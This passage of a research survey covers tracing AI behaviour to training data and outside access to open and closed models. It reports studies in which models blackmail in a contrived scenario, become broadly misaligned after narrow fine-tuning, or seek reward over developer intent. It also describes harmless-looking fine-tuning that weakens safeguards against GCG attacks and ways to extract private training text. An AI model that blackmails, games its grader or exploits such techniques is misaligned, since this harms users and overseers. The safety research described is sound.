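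| Activation steering | Changes the model's internal vectors during training so that they already express the concept | Weak when applied to the chosen answers, better when applied to the rejected ones |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves it out afterwards | No consistent improvement |

Reward shaping can reduce an unwanted behaviour more than filtering can. In theory, the best model after preference training gives each answer a probability proportional to P₀ × e^(reward/β). Suppose a model complies with a request 20% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the data gives compliance an extra reward of 2 after dividing by β, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model complies 65% of the time. Subtracting 2 from that reward returns compliance to 20%. Subtracting 3 lowers it to about 8%, which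 makes the model safer than it was before preference training.

In models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's gain on OLMES, Ai2's set of general benchmarks. A stronger correction produced more refusals, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to give up for them.

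These results show that the concept identified by the forecast matters, but not what any one pair contributed, because the edits applied to many pairs at once. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an earlier experiment on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, tested a ranking of individual pairs more directly. The researchers changed the 30,000 pairs ranked highest for a harmful behaviour and repeated DPO from the preceding checkpoint. Removing the pairs reduced harmful compliance by 63%, while swapping their chosen and rejected labels reduced it by 78%. Swapping had the larger effect because it trains the model to prefer the responses that were originally rejected, whereas removal only stops the pairs from influencing training.

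### Side effects and partial fixes

The theory behind these edits assumes that concepts are independent, which they often aren't. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by targeting one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emoji. A text search could count each kind, so the measurement did not depend on another model's judgement. Targeting one kind usually reduced the others too. Edits based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but reduced formatting less overall.

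Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to fix. DPO on Dolci increased all four that the researchers examined in Llama-3.1-8B:

- praising users who asked nonsensical physics questions
- writing questionable fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- inventing web links in answers about sensitive subjects.

The best edit reduced each behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even that was partial.

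The model kept writing the fan fiction after the researchers filtered out preference pairs that matched its typical wording. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which was used before DPO. They suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned from that data. If so, searching only the preference data could reveal a contributing cause but not enough to remove the behaviour.

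### Why removing examples can fail

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. Filtering the fine-tuning data often worked poorly as a way to remove unwanted traits, even though this finding made it look promising.

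Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal report from June 2026, investigates three traits:

- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises recent documents.
- **Blackmail:** the model uses blackmail in a highly contrived scenario designed to give it the chance.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

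Gemini 3 Flash showed all three after supervised fine-tuning, and Olmo 3 did not. The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. A model that writes these answers is called a teacher. One set of answers came from Olmo's original data, where the teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the others.

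Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the team used Olmo's original answers. Both runs used the same prompts and pretrained model, so the answers must have caused the difference. By contrast, negative emotion fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

The team then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, it used the 734 prompts for which either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it used 540 prompts that led to role-play. The pattern was the same for both traits:

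| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini's | Present |

The experiments show that Gemini's answers to the prompts in each group were enough to produce the trait, and that Olmo's answers to the same prompts were enough to prevent it. The post calls these groups both necessary and sufficient for the traits, but "necessary" is too strong, because the model still acquired each trait when the group was missing entirely.

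Removing the relevant answers leaves the model with no direct examples of how to behave on such prompts, so it has to generalise from the other Gemini answers, whereas replacing them gives it hundreds of examples of different behaviour. A developer who wants to get rid of a trait may therefore do better by rewriting the answers than by deleting them. But a successful replacement doesn't show that the original answers caused the trait, since the new ones might have suppressed it whatever its source.

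Training data attribution is difficult here for the same reason it is difficult with a fact that many documents state. If any large enough part of the data can produce a trait, every small part will have an influence near zero. The team's tests with random mixtures support this explanation. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers increased, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail.

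The team considered seven explanations for failed filtering:

| Possible explanation | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait pass through the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by a model with the same initial parameters | Unlikely, because the teacher and student began with different parameters |
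| Fine-tuning leads the model to adopt a Gemini persona that it learned about in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers a persona from the remaining answers, and that persona also has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour unspecified, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but not the main cause of the other two |
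| Some prompts produce the trait whoever answers them | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

The team could not identify which of the examples left after filtering transmitted a trait, or what those examples had in common. The team suggests that Gemini's tendency to role-play leads to blackmail, but almost every change to the mixture affected blackmail, including one with only 89 prompts. The cause of negative emotion is also unresolved. Olmo is a poor comparison for blackmail because it almost never recognised the opportunity. The Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers is a better comparison, because it recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions. When it did, it was the least likely to use blackmail.

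*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reaches a similar conclusion using Olmo. The researchers scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples with four families of attribution methods, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained from the mid-training checkpoint. They compared each result with that of removing examples at random.

### Influence on a concept instead of an answer

One possible reason for poor filtering is that a standard influence function starts from a particular answer, but the researcher wants to explain flattery or malice in general.

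Kowal and colleagues proposed Concept Influence in February 2026 to deal with this. They represent a concept as a direction v in the model's internal vectors, found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, for example. If a is the internal vector for a test input, the dot product v · a measures how strongly the concept is active. Their method uses the gradient of this number in place of the gradient of the loss on an answer:

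concept influence = (gradient of v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ (training gradient)

The rest of the influence function stays the same, including the inverse curvature H⁻¹, so the method takes just as long. Ignoring the curvature and simplifying further gives two faster scores:

projection difference = v · (vector for the training answer − vector for the model's own answer)

vector filter = v · (vector for the training answer)

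The vector filter doesn't account for the model's own answer, so it can select examples that would change the model little. Suppose one training answer scores 8 for flattery where the model's own answer scores 7.5, and another scores 5 where the model's scores 1. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher. Training on the second would change the model more, so the projection difference ranks it higher, with a gap of 4 points compared with 0.5 for the first.

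These are the times that Kowal and colleagues report for 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At the same speeds, scoring 260,000 examples would take about four hours with the vector filter and three and a half days with Concept Influence.

The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty, with faults such as bad medical advice and mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Another model then rated the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for a trait such as "evil". For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples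 chosen by Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The faster methods often matched ordinary influence functions.

Filtering probably worked better here than for Google DeepMind because the faulty half of each dataset was the main source of the trait. In the Gemini experiments, every answer came from a teacher that had the trait. Concept Influence also needs a direction that represents the right concept, but in the formatting experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, some probes for a single kind of formatting responded to formatting in general.

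### Gradients and harmless-looking safety risks

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when no training example looks harmful. Luxi He and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks on a model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. A filter that checks text for harmful content is unlikely to find such examples.

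In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues looked for them in a full post-training dataset. They first checked whether gradients could connect a fault in training data with the wider misbehaviour it causes. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then measured how closely the gradients on those answers matched those on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

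The result is an AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for a model from Mistral but 0.604 for one from Qwen, where the method would rank the wrong example higher about 40% of the time. Both tests used models that had already become misaligned, so they show that a cause can be traced afterwards, but not that the method would have predicted the problem.

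For the main experiment, the researchers scored every example in Tulu 3 by how closely its gradient matched those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20%, about 188,000 examples, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. Training on SafeTulu instead of all of Tulu 3 reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds text to a prompt to make a model comply, by up to 22%. The improvement held for Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and was larger than with filtering by a language-model judge or an earlier gradient method. General abilities mostly stayed the same or improved.

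Retraining gives better evidence than the scores alone because it confirms that removing the set helped. Why it helped is less clear. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic problems told as stories, and coding tasks answered directly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that these are neglected sources of safety problems. Another possible explanation is that the examples resemble unsafe answers in format, since both comply directly with a request. Kim and colleagues found that gradient similarity often reflects answer format. Removing random examples in the same formats would help to distinguish between these explanations.

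### A test before and after reinforcement learning

Open checkpoints also let outsiders repeat safety experiments first done on closed models. One of these experiments is about reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as a model representing its grader and adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model could do well in training while following the grader's preferences instead of its developers' intentions.

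Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI designed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in reinforcement learning on invented documents that described the preferences of the grader and those of another authority, such as users or the law. They could then measure whose preferences the model followed and whether this changed during reinforcement learning.

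*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a small project by one person during a training course, so it is weak evidence that Olmo 3 does not seek reward. Olmo's reinforcement learning may not produce the tendency, or the smaller test may have failed to detect it. vigji has published the code, training documents and results, which others can use to find out which explanation is right.

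## Who can get this access, and how far open models stand in for closed ones

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the reward-seeking test on Olmo 3, because Ai2 has published the checkpoints. Apollo Research could run the original test on closed checkpoints because OpenAI was a partner in the study. Few outsiders get that access, so most work on open models and have to judge how far their findings apply to the strongest closed ones.

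### Levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test behaviour, including whether the model recites a passage | How likely other answers were, and how training produced this one |
| Output probabilities | Measure the loss on a chosen text and attempt membership inference | Which internal mechanisms and training texts mattered |
| Parameters | Calculate internal vectors and gradients on any text, and fine-tune the model | What the model trained on, and when a behaviour appeared |
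| Fully open model | Search the corpus, compare checkpoints, score training examples and retrain | Where text written by other models came from, and anything the developer did not record |
| Inside the developer | All of this, on the strongest models | What other companies' models trained on |

Many commercial services that return probabilities give them only for the few most likely tokens. This is often not enough to measure the loss on a text, which requires the probability of every token in the text, including the unlikely ones.

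Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its parameters. Researchers can use this to measure how new text changes the finished model. As Wei and colleagues argued, the result does not show what similar text contributed to the original training.

Other releases fall between open-weight and fully open. NVIDIA published the parameters, training recipes and large portions of the training data for its Nemotron 3 models, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI*. A researcher who finds a passage in the published data has good evidence that NVIDIA used it, but a passage that doesn't appear there may still be in the unpublished data.

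### What researchers asked for and what developers offer

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published safety research and interviews with AI researchers about the access they needed. Some had dropped projects, including studies of behaviour that only the most capable models show, because they could not get suitable access. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it without knowing how the developer had built and trained the model.

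Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API, an interface that would give trusted researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Its core features would include output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions, families of related models and information about pretraining datasets. They list gradients and training checkpoints as possible kinds of access, but not as core features. A developer could therefore adopt the whole proposal and outsiders would still be unable to use most methods for tracing behaviour to training data.

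In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems. With parameters and gradients, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They also argued for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, and suggested that secure interfaces and work on the developer's premises could prevent leaks.

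Leading companies still offer the public much less than this. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic neither release their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it published the parameters of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, though not their training data. Some Chinese developers also publish parameters but disclose little about how they built their models.

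Developers of closed models do some of this research themselves, as Anthropic did with influence functions and Google DeepMind did with Gemini's fine-tuning data. Outsiders can read the results but cannot check them or choose which behaviour to investigate next.

### Why developers withhold data and checkpoints

Copyright gives companies a strong reason to keep a training corpus private, because authors and publishers could search a public one for their work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Licences can also forbid a company from sharing text it has paid for. argmin's *Open and Shut*, a newsletter post in favour of open models, criticises the rules as confusing even for printed books and e-books. Training on a scanned copy of a purchased book can count as fair use, while training on the e-book can breach its licence.

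Privacy is another concern, because a company that trains on customers' conversations could not publish them without exposing those customers. Web pages contain personal details too. Ai2 masked email addresses and phone numbers in Dolma, but a name beside a medical history has no fixed pattern that software can reliably match.

Companies also want to protect their methods from competitors and prevent misuse. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for omitting details of its data and training from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Bucknall and Trager note that keeping a model behind an interface limits the spread of dangerous abilities and gives governments more time to prepare. An early checkpoint may be easier to misuse than the finished model because it has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

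The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold ordinary web text, which is already public, but a better reason to withhold the parameters of a very capable model. Copyright and privacy apply most to the training data, although a checkpoint can also reproduce passages it has memorised.

Developers who publish everything reply that a company's assurances cannot replace evidence that others can examine. Ai2 cites outside research that depended on its data and checkpoints, including work on demographic bias in clinical uses and on whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. Eric Xing of IFM told Reuters that K2 Horizon was meant to show policymakers that an open model can perform competitively. argmin makes the moral argument that models built from humanity's collective culture should be open to everyone.

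Ai2's examples are good evidence that publication helps research, and the Common Pile shows that developers can train a useful small model with much less copyright risk. But neither gives a company that sells access to its models a commercial reason to help its competitors. Ai2 and IFM do not depend on such sales in the same way, so they have less to lose by publishing.

### Interfaces that keep the data private

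A developer could answer some questions about a model without sharing the model or its data. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service for researchers, already does something similar for open-weight models too large for most university groups to run. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

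1. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, an extension of the programming library PyTorch. The experiment might ask for a layer's internal vectors, change them or calculate a gradient.
2. NNsight turns the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to a server that has already loaded the model.
3. The server carries out these operations while the model runs.
4. It returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

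A developer of closed models could run a similar service, though it would need to restrict the operations so that nobody could copy the parameters. Access to gradients would still not be enough for training data attribution, because outsiders cannot calculate the gradient on a training example without having the example.

Returning training gradients to outsiders could expose the training data. In the earlier model that predicts the mean, anyone who knows that θ is 5 and the gradient is −4 can work out that the data point is 9. Text is much harder to recover from a language model's gradients, but researchers have done it in some settings. A safer service would calculate the influence scores itself and return only totals for large categories of text. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer's calculations and could not check whether a high-scoring category matched the query in content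 or just in format.

Search services could also leak private text. Suppose a company let outsiders count phrases in its private data, as researchers already can with the Pile. Someone who knew the start of a document could recover the rest by requesting the count of those words followed by each possible next word, keeping a word with a count above zero, and repeating the process. Refusing to report counts below 100 would make this much harder, but it would also hide the rare facts and passages that researchers often want to trace.

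A developer could let outside researchers plant text in its corpus without revealing the rest of its data. The researchers would write passages, and the developer would add each one a randomly chosen number of times, as in *Hubble*. After training, the researchers could measure memorisation from output probabilities alone. The developer would have to cooperate before training, and the results would cover only the planted text.

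### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025 and has had the power to enforce the requirement since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

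The template asks for:

- the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in broad ranges
- the names of large public datasets, and general information about licensed and other private data
- a description of the developer's web crawling, with the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether the developer used data from its customers, and from which services
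- whether it used synthetic data, and which models on the market produced it
- the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

This can help a large publisher find out whether a company crawled its website, but it is much too coarse for attribution. One size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which covers both Pythia's 300 billion and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. A domain name does not show which pages remained after filtering, how many copies of them the model processed, or when it processed them.

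If a closed model gives a false date for a battle, the summary might show that the developer crawled a history website, but not whether the page with the false date was in the training mix or influenced the answer. This lack of detail is deliberate, since the Act's introductory text says the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed and take account of trade secrets.

### Text written by models with unknown data

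Even with a fully open model, tracing can stop at a document that another model wrote. argmin describes several uses of other companies' models in Olmo's data:

| Model | Use in Olmo's data | What outsiders can still trace |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Annotations used to create FineMath, a collection of mathematics pages | The pages themselves, but not what shaped Llama's judgements |
| Qwen | Generated some of the later mathematics data | The generated text, but not what Qwen learned it from |
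| GPT-4 | Supplied written-out reasoning for harder problems | The reasoning, but not what GPT-4 learned it from |

Suppose an Olmo model makes an unusual mistake in algebra, and a search of its training data finds the same mistake in a solution that Qwen wrote. Researchers can remove that solution and others like it, retrain Olmo and measure the effect. But they cannot find out whether Qwen copied the mistake from a textbook, learned it from another model or produced it without a source, because they don't have Qwen's training data.

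The gap also affects searches for leaked test questions. If Qwen was trained on a benchmark, the text it generated for Olmo's data could contain close variants of the questions, and nobody could check Qwen's corpus to find out where they came from. The Gemini experiments suggest that models can also pass on traits through answers that seem unrelated to those traits.

Newer corpora can contain far more synthetic text. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that IFM's software produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and about 45% of it would be synthetic if it included all of those tokens.

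IFM has released and documented the software that created its data. This should help researchers trace a synthetic passage back to the instructions and any source text used to generate it, but if the process involved a closed model, they still cannot see that model's training data. Using only fully open models to generate text would solve this, although researchers would then have to trace the behaviour through two training runs. The Pile has much less of this problem because EleutherAI released it in 2020, before model-written text was common on the web.

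### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Some findings hold across a wide range of open models. Pythia models of different sizes formed similar components after similar amounts of training. Preference training on Ai2's data reduced refusals of harmful requests in Olmo and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Developers of closed models also use pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so at least some findings probably carry over to their models.

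The most useful evidence comes from findings that researchers have tested on both open and closed models. Filtering fine-tuning data often failed to remove unwanted traits from Gemini, a closed model, and it also worked poorly on Olmo, an open one. This suggests that the difficulty is not specific to one company's data.

Larger models can learn from their data differently than smaller ones. In Anthropic's study, influential text became more abstract as the models grew, so studying only the 810-million-parameter model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the 52-billion-parameter one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most interpretability research uses models well behind the best open-weight ones, which lag behind the best closed ones.

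Post-training may be a bigger obstacle. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and that the gap was growing. vigji's small test did not find reward-seeking in Olmo 3, but this is weak evidence that it would be absent from a closed model trained with much more reinforcement learning on different tasks.

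Private data can also produce behaviour that open models do not have. Olmo 3 showed none of the three unwanted traits that Google DeepMind studied in Gemini, so outsiders could not have used it to investigate what caused them. Google DeepMind could investigate the causes because it had Gemini's pretrained model to experiment on.

Findings about how training works are therefore more likely to carry over to closed models than findings about which text caused a behaviour. We can reasonably expect that repetition increases memorisation in a closed model, or that preference data can reward something its developers did not intend. We have much less reason to expect book-club questions to support a closed model's social reasoning, since the most helpful categories of text differed even among three open models of about the same size.

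Researchers can sometimes test part of a finding on a closed model using only its outputs. For example, they could ask it about the invented drug "dimicillin". If it describes an antibiotic, it probably relies on the ending of the name, as Olmo 3 often does. But they could not test whether it relies on endings more for drugs that are rare in its training data, because they could not count how often each drug's name appears there.

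### Who pays for fully open models

This research depends heavily on a few developers, most importantly Ai2. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded it $152 million to build open models and computing infrastructure for science. NVIDIA contributed $77 million of this. The computing cluster began operating in May 2026. NVIDIA sells the hardware that such models need, so it has a commercial interest in more people training them.

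The award provides about $30 million a year for five years. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think at $2.75 million, but Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort. If that share applied here, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million, or half a year's funding. Training a model with ten times as many parameters, all of them active, on the same amount of text would cost about $27.5 million for the final run alone.

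Ai2's position became less certain in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, said it was very hard for a non-profit to train models at the largest scale. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Luca Soldaini, the lead author of the Dolma paper, was among them. Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation named the Fund for Science and Technology, also switched from providing an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals.

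A report from Taiwan went further. 陳, in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*, wrote that Ai2 had announced a sharp cut in its investment in open models, including Olmo. The departures and the change in funding make a cut plausible, but Ai2's own statements describe continued work:

- In March, Hilf said that all programmes planned for 2026 had full funding and that the NSF and NVIDIA project would continue, as GeekWire reported.
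- In May, the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said in an interview published by Ai2 that open models "remain fundamental". That month Iz Beltagy, a research lead on the Olmo team, included larger-scale pretraining among its plans.
- In October, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.
- In November, Ai2 released Olmicro, with five newly pretrained models.

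Ai2 has therefore not stopped pretraining, but Olmicro doesn't show that Ai2 can still produce models at the scale of Olmo 3. Pretraining the largest Olmicro model took less than a tenth of the compute used for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, assuming compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Lambert wrote that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3, although colleagues did good work in the spring of 2026.

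IFM, part of MBZUAI, now offers a larger-scale alternative, but the institute has existed only since May 2025, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). Reuters describes the K2 Horizon launch as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI, so future releases may depend on whether openness still serves that aim.

The K2 Horizon release also looks more complete than it did at its launch. Xing's paper, published in November, lists checkpoints from every training stage, the pretraining data, logs and code as part of the release. If the files match this description, researchers can study the training of a 375-billion-parameter model without waiting for Ai2 to build one that size.

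Existing models remain useful even if their developers stop making new ones, as long as somebody keeps the files online. But if Ai2 and IFM both reduced their work, researchers would have to study increasingly old models, and their findings would apply less well to the models people use.
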